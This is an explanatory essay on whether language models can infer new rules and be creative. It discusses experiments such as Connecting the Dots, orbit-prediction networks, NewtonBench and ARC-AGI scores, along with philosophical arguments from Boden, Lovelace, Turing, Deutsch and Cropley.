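
### Stating a rule that no document contains

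In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact from evidence spread over thousands of training documents and then put it into words. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between a known city and an unknown one with a label such as "City 50337". The unknown cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away so that the model could not pick the nearest one, and the experimenters added errors to the distances so that it could not match them to memorised figures.

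After training the model on about 5,000 such statements for each place, the researchers asked it which city "City 50337" was. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The extra training had included no questions of this kind. On average, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It also did better than the baseline on questions that required another step, such as which food people commonly eat in the city.

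Other tasks used rules instead of places. In one, the model received extra training on inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. It could then write correct Python definitions for most of the simple ones, even a function like *x* + 883, which is much less likely to be in its pretraining text than *x* + 1.

In another task, the model saw flips of a biased coin one by one. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities that the trained models gave to each answer indicated the correct coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

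These models did not retrieve the answers, since no document identified City 50337 as Paris or defined the function. But the models had already encountered Paris and addition in pretraining, so they were choosing among known possibilities. They were also unreliable. They did poorly on functions that combined multiplication and addition, and when the data mixed two unnamed functions, they did better than chance but still poorly overall. Putting the same documents in GPT-3.5's prompt worked worse than training on them, though the experimenters did not let it reason in writing.

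### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later showed that a single law of gravity accounts for this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also find Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. It used the same architecture as a language model, with coordinates in place of words. It predicted orbits that were not in its training data with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

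They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using this law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to output the forces, but its outputs were badly wrong.

To find out what the network was doing instead, Vafa and colleagues had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)) and did not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the data were good enough.

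A second experiment suggests how a network can predict so well without learning the law. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on moves from the board game Othello, and the networks nearly always predicted legal moves. When the experimenters had one network reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong. But its version frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real board, so the network had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

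*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with the planets to the way Vafa's team set up the network. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented bin 3,500 as no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 12, and even after 20 billion tokens it had learned only roughly which bins were close together. It therefore could not work out the distances it needed for Newton's law.

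They fixed this by giving the network continuous coordinates and adding noise to the positions in its training data, so that small errors did not build up. The new network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. It represented forces only after they also limited how many past positions it received. If the time steps are short, Newton's law gives the next position from just the current position and the one before. A network that receives the whole orbit can predict the next position by continuing the curve, without representing forces.

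So this architecture can learn something like Newton's law from data, but under conditions that Liu's team chose with the law in mind. Newton had to work out a useful way of describing motion himself. Vafa's result is still a reason not to infer from good predictions that a model has found the rule behind them.

Neither network was a language model trained on ordinary text. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, with no hint that these numbers were forces, and had to predict the values at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor.

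### Inventing laws of physics and choosing tests

Physics textbooks contain Newton's law, so a language model that states it may only be remembering it. NewtonBench, a set of tasks by Zheng and colleagues, avoids this problem by changing the laws. In one task, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance, and the model has to discover this by choosing experiments and reading the results. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, which vary in the difficulty of the hidden equation and the complexity of the system around it. A formula that predicts well but has the wrong form does not count as a discovery. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), for example, another model judges whether the answer is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, apart from the values of the constants, and a separate score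 measures predictive error on 5,000 inputs.

Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models in 2025. The strongest could recover hidden laws, but they succeeded much less often as the surrounding system became more complicated, or when the measurements contained even small errors. The better models sometimes did worse when they could run code, because they stopped exploring and settled for a formula that fitted fairly well.

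More recent benchmarks point to similar weaknesses. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) alters published formulas, for example by adding a distance term to a law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. Models had trouble finding laws that both fitted the data and made scientific sense. They also did not consistently choose the best of their own candidate laws, so in those cases they had difficulty judging hypotheses rather than producing them.

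*EurekaBench* (2026) has agents propose mechanisms for real scientific problems, such as turbulence in a fusion reactor. The best agents came close to or exceeded the human reference in predictive accuracy, but scored far lower on whether their mechanisms gave scientists any insight. Insight is harder to score than accuracy, but a critic who thinks the models only extend patterns would expect this gap.

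Wason's puzzle isolates the skill of choosing tests. *Failing to Falsify* mentions an earlier set of 50 puzzles of this type on which no model got more than 26% right. That score can't be compared directly with Wason's 21 out of 29, because his volunteers all had to find the same rule and could guess again after a wrong answer.

Psychologists used to consider it irrational to propose only triples that fit one's own guess. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) follows a more careful analysis that Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha published in 1987. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "increasing by two", the triple 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but gets the answer "no", which refutes the guess. The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because his rule was broader than the obvious guess. A fair test of language models therefore has to include rules both narrower and broader than the obvious guess.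 Otherwise, a model that has merely learned to propose unusual triples will score well.

### Models trained on old text

Felin and Holweg claimed that a language model trained before 1903 would have repeated the experts' doubts about powered flight. One direct way to test such claims is to train a model only on old text and see what it can work out. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes one attempt, in which the researcher Michael Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1900.

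According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* on Hugging Face, after training the model on old text, Hla also used reinforcement learning to train it on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model had to reason about why that physics could not explain them. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later version scored higher.

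Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, because someone who knew what physicists later concluded chose the observations that mattered and rewarded the model for reasoning well about them. The physicists of 1900 had to work out which of many puzzling results called for a new theory. A poor score would also be hard to interpret, because the model is tiny by current standards and was trained on far less text than a modern chatbot.

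Another project, Talkie, has trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931. One of its research questions, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. That would be a much harder test than NewtonBench, because general relativity required a new idea of what gravity is, not just a different exponent in a familiar formula.

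### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, who compares trained models to a static database, also designed ARC, the best-known test of whether a system can find new rules. It reflects his view that intelligence is a matter of how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid has crooked green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the second grid, the black squares inside the loops are yellow and nothing else has changed. The rule is to fill in the enclosed areas. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the second, with every square coloured correctly.

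*ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version, explains that every puzzle is unique and requires only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and connectedness. Memorised facts don't help, and ordinary people can solve the puzzles without training.

Models did very badly on this version at first. When it launched in March 2025, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% that spring. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the best scored 24%. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refined its solutions. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude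 Opus 5*, 2026). Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts GPT-5.6 Sol above 90% as well.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small video games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player must experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning, so the games test how well players choose experiments as well as how well they use rules.

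The scoring also penalises blind trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a level's score is the number of actions a good human player needed, divided by the number the model needed, and then squared. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%, and one that takes fewer actions than the human gets no bonus.

| Date | Model | Set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
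|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | Standard | Below 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The last two scores belong to the same model and differ because of the harness, the program that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticised this in July. After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, and once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting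 it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* introduces the second harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. These features contain no information about the games. In an earlier reply to OpenAI, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer.

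The standard score is the right one for comparing models, because they all face the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. But the standard harness also tests how well a model can summarise what it will need before it forgets everything else. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra can find the rules of an unfamiliar game. In the set-up that produced that score, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

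ARC Prize found in Astra's notes that it had invented a compact notation for objects, their positions and the effects of each control, and used it to plan several moves ahead. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards as it came across them, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

The developers may have trained their models for this kind of game, even if not for these particular ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic already knew the format when it made Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in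 a less familiar way. Astra came later still, so it may have had such training too. This training would make the scores a poorer guide to how models cope with new kinds of problem, though a model still has to find the particular rules of each hidden game.

### How the two complaints fare

The claim that language models only retrieve stored cases is false as a general claim. GPT-3.5 had no stored sentence identifying City 50337, and a model could not look up the rules of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. The evidence fits fairly well with the weaker claim that models find new rules only when these are made of familiar parts. The rules tested involve arithmetic, powers of distance or guards patrolling a maze, and Opus 5 had trouble when the combination was unusual. But people also build new rules from old ideas, as Deutsch says, so a critic would have to show that people can go further from what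 they know than models can.

Finding made-up rules does not refute the complaint that language models only do induction, and the planet network clearly predicted without explaining. Astra's play is harder to describe as induction alone. It chose actions to learn how a game worked, wrote down a guess about the mechanics and corrected the guess when its predictions failed. This resembles Popper's conjecture and criticism more than extending a pattern in given data. However, the games have small, fixed sets of rules, whereas Chomsky's example of an explanation was the curvature of space-time. No experiment described here has shown a model reaching an idea of that kind from older physics, and the low insight scores on EurekaBench suggest that agents are still much better at predicting than at explaining.

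## What creativity is, and the arguments that language models lack it

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity requires an idea or product to be both original and effective, meaning useful, correct or otherwise suited to its purpose. Einstein's account of gravity as the curvature of space-time was both. The definition excludes a random string of letters, which has no use, and a copied proof, which is not original. The philosopher Margaret Boden, who spent decades comparing human creativity with computer programs, defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Franceschelli and Musolesi compare her definition to patent law, which usually requires an invention to be useful, new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field.

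Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A girl may notice that she can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The idea is new to her, though mathematicians have known it for centuries. A language model's training text may contain almost anything that people have published, so researchers can rarely be sure that an old idea is new to the model.

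Her three kinds of creativity differ in what happens to the existing ideas:

- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new things within an existing style or theory. Johann Sebastian Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* has preludes and fugues in every major and minor key, and so explores what the system of keys allows.
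- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were previously unthinkable. Arnold Schoenberg did this around 1908 when he gave up the rule that a piece of music has a home key.

### Creativity in the work and in the maker

A judge can apply all these definitions to a finished work without knowing who or what made it. Franceschelli and Musolesi call this the functionalist view. In their ontological view, creativity also depends on how the work came about, including whether the maker found the task interesting, intended to make something and learned from earlier works. They think agents come closer to meeting these conditions than models alone do, because an agent can draft an answer, evaluate it and try again before returning anything. But the agent still works on tasks given to it, and finishing one doesn't change the model's weights.

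In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Vincent Carchidi uses an older sense of "creativity". He follows Chomsky, who held that ordinary human speech is creative because it is unlimited and appropriate to the situation, yet no stimulus controls it. This is Chomsky's version of an idea from René Descartes, who argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words when someone touched it, but could never arrange them to answer sensibly whatever people said to it. In 1959 Chomsky argued that stimuli don't control speech in his criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who treated speech as responses to stimuli. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", but might equally say that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low, so we only find out which stimulus was supposedly in control after the person has spoken.

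*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a 2026 paper, applies this to language models. It argues that they are productive, meaning that they can build endless new structures from a system of elements, but not creative. A model produces output whenever it receives input, and only then. This is also true of an agent, even if it takes many actions between the request and the result. On this account, an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős was productive but unfree, and would have been just as unfree if it had understood the disproof.

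The prompt causes the model to start writing, but it doesn't determine what the model writes in the way Skinner's theory required. Nobody who reads the prompt "comment on this painting" can tell whether the model will mention the wallpaper. The paper fairly answers that random variation isn't freedom. Yet human speech may also have internal causes that are too complicated to trace, and the main evidence against this is that nobody has identified them. The clearer difference is that people speak without being asked, which is a matter of initiative. The paper also accepts that productivity without freedom could have large effects on society, so it gives no reason to expect a limit on what the models can produce.

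### Lovelace's objection

The most famous argument that machines can't be creative is a century older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to tell it to do. She suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form, but in her view the originality would belong to whoever wrote the instructions.

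Alan Turing replied in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" that people can't be certain their own original work didn't grow from a seed their teachers planted, even if they object that machines never do anything really new. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He thought this claim depended on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered common among philosophers and mathematicians.

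Surprise alone proves little, since a dropped plate also breaks in ways that nobody predicted. Turing's better reply to Lovelace concerns learning. She had no reason to imagine a machine that learned, but he proposed building a simple program and educating it like a child. He expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Likewise, engineers write a language model's training procedure, but none of them could write down the rules by which the finished model summarises a novel. So the model does things that people don't know how to order it to do.

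Deutsch also rejects Lovelace's objection, although he thinks language models lack creativity. In his 2012 essay he argues that a general-purpose computer could in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. Some program could therefore originate whatever a brain can, even if no one yet knows how to write it.

A modern version of the objection credits the person who writes the prompt. Franceschelli and Musolesi report a strong correlation between how creative a prompt is and how creative the output is, and say that vague prompts tend to produce slop. They quote Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who held that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. This is a good reason to share the credit with a writer who spends an afternoon refining a detailed prompt, but a poor one for sharing it with someone who merely states a conjecture and asks for a proof or disproof,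 because that prompt contains nothing about how to find one.

### Whether people do more than recombine

If the new idea isn't in the prompt, a critic may say that its parts were in the training text. Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, accepts that AI may "remix and recycle our knowledge in interesting ways" but thinks it will stay "forever trapped in the vocabulary we've encoded" (quoted in Landymore, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*). *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (University of Essex, 2025) makes a milder claim, that the models may "reinforce combinatorial rather than conceptual creativity". *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI* (Deng, 2024) argues that AI is excellent at associative creativity but cannot achieve original creativity.

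Whether recombining is a serious limitation depends on what the pieces are. If they are tokens, the charge is true but harmless, as it is for English books, which all recombine 26 letters. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10<sup>94</sup> different passages of 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Those passages include any theory that someone can state in 20 of those tokens, so the hard part is finding the theory among them.

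The charge is more serious if the pieces are ideas, but it applies to people too. Darwin combined Thomas Malthus's point that populations outgrow their food supply with what he knew about how breeders improve their animals. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, the consultant Iliya Rybchin says that people and language models rely on the same mechanism, "recombining stored patterns under constraints", but nobody knows the human mechanism well enough to say it is the same.

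Some human achievements don't look like joining two ideas. Euclid's geometry assumes that through any point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to that line. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove this from his other assumptions. In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai instead assumed that there could be more than one parallel, and found that the resulting geometry made sense. Beaney and Kunicki, in *Integrational creativity*, try to cover the richest cases of human creativity by adding transformation to the combining and blending that earlier theories described.

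Non-Euclidean geometry is a recombination if operations such as denying, reversing and generalising count as pieces, since it combines an old assumption with the operation of denying it. But then almost any idea is a recombination, and the models' training data is full of examples of these operations too. If the operations don't count, the critic has to show that models can't carry them out. A chatbot will drop one of Euclid's assumptions when asked, but it's much less clear that it would have picked out the one worth dropping in 1820.

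The philosopher Davide Andrea Zappulli, in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, thinks that people don't only recombine ideas but also see things in new ways, and that this takes a living body. He draws on the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from before 221 BCE. In one of its stories, a king gives Huizi a gourd that weighs more than a hundred pounds. Huizi tries to use it in the usual ways, but it's too heavy to lift as a water container and too big for a ladle, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't float in it on the rivers and lakes.

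Zappulli holds that the world has a structure of its own but that we can divide it up in different ways, much as people can see different things in an inkblot. He criticises Boden for placing creativity among concepts that a person already has, because he thinks it begins earlier, in perception, when a living body interacts with the world and tries different ways of grasping it. De Jaegher (2025), in *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity*, argues that creativity comes from things mattering to someone, and that nothing matters to a system with no will to live.

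The story gives this view little support. Huizi had a living body and handled the gourd, but he still got stuck. Readers who have never touched a gourd understand Zhuangzi's solution from the words alone. If creativity requires interacting with the world, a robot with cameras and arms might qualify. Moruzzi (2022) found in a survey that the physical side of such machines helps people see their work with human artists as a creative collaboration, but a survey of people's judgments doesn't show whether a robot is creative.

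If creativity requires being alive, no robot can be creative, but anyone who holds this view has to explain why being alive affects which ideas a system can reach. De Jaegher's point helps explain why people create, and perhaps why their work moves others, but it doesn't identify any idea that a machine could not have.

### Cropley's formula

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, claims to have calculated how creative a language model can be. His article appeared in the *Journal of Creative Behavior* in November 2025. In the university's announcement (2025), he says that the creativity of language models cannot exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and "can never reach professional or expert standards under current design principles".

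Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the reasoning. Cropley starts from the standard definition and multiplies effectiveness by novelty. He links both to the probability that a model gives to the next word. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it fits, but everyone expects it. "Growling cloud" is novel but makes no sense. If *p* stands for effectiveness and novelty is whatever is left over, 1 − *p*, then creativity is

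$$C=p(1-p)=\tfrac14-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The squared term can't be negative, so *C* is at most 1/4, which it reaches only when *p* is one half. Words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.09.

The algebra is correct, but the ceiling of 0.25 comes entirely from the assumption that every gain in effectiveness is an equal loss of novelty. If the two could vary separately, the maximum would be 1. Cropley accepts that human writers can achieve both at once, but a language model can calculate the probability of each word in human writing too, so the same formula would also limit *Hamlet* to 0.25.

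Dolan mentions that the straight-line relation between novelty and effectiveness simplifies ideas from information theory, where the usual measure of how surprising a word is is −log *p*. Multiplying that by *p* moves the peak to a probability of about 0.37, and its height is 0.37 with natural logarithms or 0.53 with logarithms to base 2. Since the height depends on such choices, it's hard to see why the boundary between amateur and professional work should be at 0.25, where Cropley places it.

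A word's probability is also a bad measure of how effective it is. ChatGPT's early answer about the steel and the feathers was probable but wrong. The measure is even worse for a whole work. If each of the 1,000 tokens in a story has a probability of one half, the story has a probability of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>, so every long text would count as almost completely ineffective. If we average the tokens' scores instead, the story gets 0.25, but so does any washing-machine manual whose tokens have the same probabilities. The murderer's identity in a detective story can astonish readers even though every sentence leading up to it is ordinary.

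A system can estimate how expected a choice is separately from how good it is. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, did this in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. It estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play one of its moves, but it also estimated that the move was good for its chances of winning, and it won the game. AlphaGo was not a language model, but reinforcement learning on checked answers similarly rewards language models for answers that work. Cropley's analysis assumes that the model simply picks or samples one word after another, and leaves out many ways of prompting the model or editing its output.

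Dolan is right that the most probable continuation is often a cliché. He also cites studies that rank AI stories and solutions in the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. But those studies tested particular models, so they can't show that later ones will do no better.

### Adding a dimension

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a more precise account of what the models might be missing. Suppose a surveyor measures the height of the ground every ten metres along a straight path. Estimating the height between two measurements is interpolation, and estimating it beyond the last one is extrapolation. Ord's term for estimating it twenty metres to the side of the path is hyperpolation, because the new point lies off the line that contains all the data.

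Mathematicians did something similar when they introduced complex numbers. The square of an ordinary number is never negative, so no collection of squares along the number line would suggest a number whose square is −1. They placed this number, *i*, off the line and kept the usual rules of algebra, which gives a square for every point on a plane:

$$(a+bi)^2=a^2-b^2+2abi$$

When *b* is 0, this equals *a*<sup>2</sup>. Infinitely many other formulas also equal *a*<sup>2</sup> on the line but differ elsewhere. The data fit all of them, so mathematicians needed another reason to choose this one, which was that the old rules would still hold.

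Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that language models interpolate and extrapolate but do not yet hyperpolate. They say transformational creativity requires hyperpolation, because changing the rules of a field means altering or dropping one of its dimensions. A model draws its output from a probability distribution learned from human text. When an agent writes itself a new tool, the tool comes from the same distribution, so in their view it fills a gap in the existing space without changing it. They make an exception for further training that pushes a model away from human text.

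For interpolation, at least, the geometry is less intuitive than it looks. Take 100 random examples with one measurement each. A new example falls between the smallest and the largest about 98% of the time. If each example has 1,000 independent measurements, the chance that the new one stays within the earlier range on all of them is

$$\left(\frac{99}{101}\right)^{1000}\approx 2\times10^{-9}$$

or two in a billion. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), which LeCun co-wrote, uses a stricter definition of interpolation and reaches the same conclusion: unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a new case almost never lies among the old ones. Networks that do well on new images or sentences are therefore already extrapolating. This answers critics who say that models only fill in gaps, but it doesn't answer Ord's point, which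 concerns leaving the space altogether.

A model can leave the space of a problem without leaving the space of human language, so it matters which space we mean. Suppose a gardener gives a model a table of plant heights and hours of sunlight, and it replies that she should also measure the acidity of the soil. The reply uses only familiar words, but it adds a dimension to her problem. This is a modest example, since soil acidity is a standard thing to check.

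A language model's distribution over text has no outer limit either, because the model ordinarily gives every token a probability above zero. Every possible text therefore has some chance of appearing, including the next revolutionary theory. The chance may be so small that nobody would see the text in the lifetime of the universe. That makes the search extremely hard in practice, but different training or a better method of choosing among outputs could make it easier.

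This would be difficult to settle by experiment. Researchers can train a network on data from a space with a certain number of dimensions and then test it in one with more dimensions. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone could do this systematically for real problems, because choosing the extra dimension requires the creativity that the test is meant to detect. They expect the best evidence to come from events, such as agents starting an unprecedented artistic style.

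### New explanations, and music before Bach

Deutsch uses "creativity" for the ability to make new explanations. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* defends his view that creativity is all or nothing: humans have it, animals don't, and AIs don't have it yet. Deutsch calls a mind that has it a universal explainer, because it can come to understand anything that can be understood. The blog supports this by comparing the alternative, a limit on what people can comprehend, to a restriction imposed by a god.

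An original and effective soap slogan is creative in the standard sense but not in Deutsch's, because it explains nothing. He doesn't exclude art, though. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that beauty is partly objective and that artists solve problems about it.

The all-or-nothing claim is hard to apply to small cases. GPT-6 Astra's corrected guesses about the ARC-AGI-3 games were at least modest explanations of something new to it. Deutsch can answer that a universal explainer must be able to do this for any subject. But then neither one good explanation nor one failure would prove whether a machine has creativity.

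The same challenge applies to music. If engineers trained a model on all the music written before Bach and nothing later, could it ever compose music like his? A critic would expect it to only ever produce competent imitations of composers like Buxtehude and Corelli. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what earlier composers did, so it would assign a low probability to Bach's choices wherever he departed from them.

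Bach himself learned from much of this music. At 20 he walked about 400 kilometres to Lübeck to hear Buxtehude play, and he later arranged Vivaldi's concertos for keyboard. In Boden's terms, much of his work was exploratory, because he took forms such as the fugue further than anyone before him. But he also had instruments to try things on, pupils and congregations who reacted, and years of revising his own drafts. A model that has only been pretrained has had none of this, so its failure might be due to a lack of experience rather than an inability to be creative.

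It's also unclear what would count as success. Requiring the model to write Bach's actual works would be too strict, since even Handel, who was born in the same year, didn't write them. A fairer test is whether the model would produce new music that listeners value as highly as Bach's. Listeners of Bach's time would have been unreliable judges, though. Leipzig's town council wanted Telemann and then Graupner before it appointed Bach in 1723, and in 1737 the critic Johann Adolph Scheibe called his music turgid and confused.

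### Variation, selection and the judge

People who think that such a model could succeed often describe creativity as variation plus selection. Evolution produced wings and eyes by keeping the few random changes that helped, without explaining or aiming at anything. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought also works by producing variations blindly and keeping the good ones. In Live Science's article, James Lei, the head of a legal technology company, similarly calls creativity "generation plus selection against a purpose".

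Language models make variation cheap. Suppose only one draft in a thousand is any good. The chance of getting at least one good draft in 3,000 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.95$$

But someone still has to find the good work, and when it is rare, even a judge who seldom makes mistakes can approve mostly bad drafts. Suppose about three of 3,000 drafts are good, and a judge recognises every good draft but wrongly approves one bad draft in a hundred. The judge will approve about three good drafts and thirty bad ones, so about ten in eleven approved drafts will be bad.

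In some fields a program can judge results almost perfectly, for example by checking a formal proof, running the tests for a piece of code or counting the points in a game. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from who won. Deep Dish predicts that reinforcement learning will produce excellent specialised tools of this kind, but objects that "almost nothing in real life looks like this". No program can judge whether a fugue is better than Buxtehude's, and if people listen to the drafts and choose among them, some of the creativity is theirs.

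Cameron Shackell of Queensland University of Technology writes that AI creativity doesn't stem from "the evolutionary clash of mind and world". This is less true of an agent that runs experiments than of a chatbot, because the agent can learn from the results that its guess was wrong.

Transformational creativity is even harder to judge, because the standards have to change along with the work. At the première of Schoenberg's Second String Quartet in 1908, part of the audience laughed and shouted. A judge who had learned only from music that people already admired would have agreed with them. Human culture partly deals with this problem by revising its judgments over time. Bach's *St Matthew Passion* was largely forgotten until Felix Mendelssohn conducted it in 1829, nearly eighty years after Bach's death, so a critic who requires a creative machine to contain its own complete judge is asking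 for more than Bach had. But Bach and Schoenberg still had to decide which departures from convention to keep while others disliked them. It's unclear how to train a model to do that, because a reward based on existing preferences would penalize those departures.

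## How language models score on tests of creativity

Psychologists often test creativity by measuring divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list as many unusual uses as they can for a common object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* uses a brick as an example, with building a house as a typical answer and using it as a paperweight as a more creative one. Raters score the answers, which takes time and depends on their taste. The test also relies on a handful of objects, so a language model may have been trained on good answers posted online.

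The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. People name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. The program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it. "Cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, but "cat" and "justice" don't. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is the average distance between the words in a pair, multiplied by 100:

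$$\text{score}=\frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr)$$

Here cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100. People who do well on this task also tend to do well on other creativity tests.

### A comparison with 100,000 people

Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the word task. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026. They used the scores of 100,000 English speakers, half of them women, with equal numbers from five age groups. They gave each model the test 500 times, in a new conversation each time.

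GPT-4 beat the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly matched it. GPT-4-turbo, though newer, did clearly worse than GPT-4. GPT-4 did best at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable words more often. At that setting, its average was higher than 72% of the human scores, compared with 96% in the earlier study. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also tested a longer list of models, released up to June 2025. Several of them beat the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people, let alone the top tenth.

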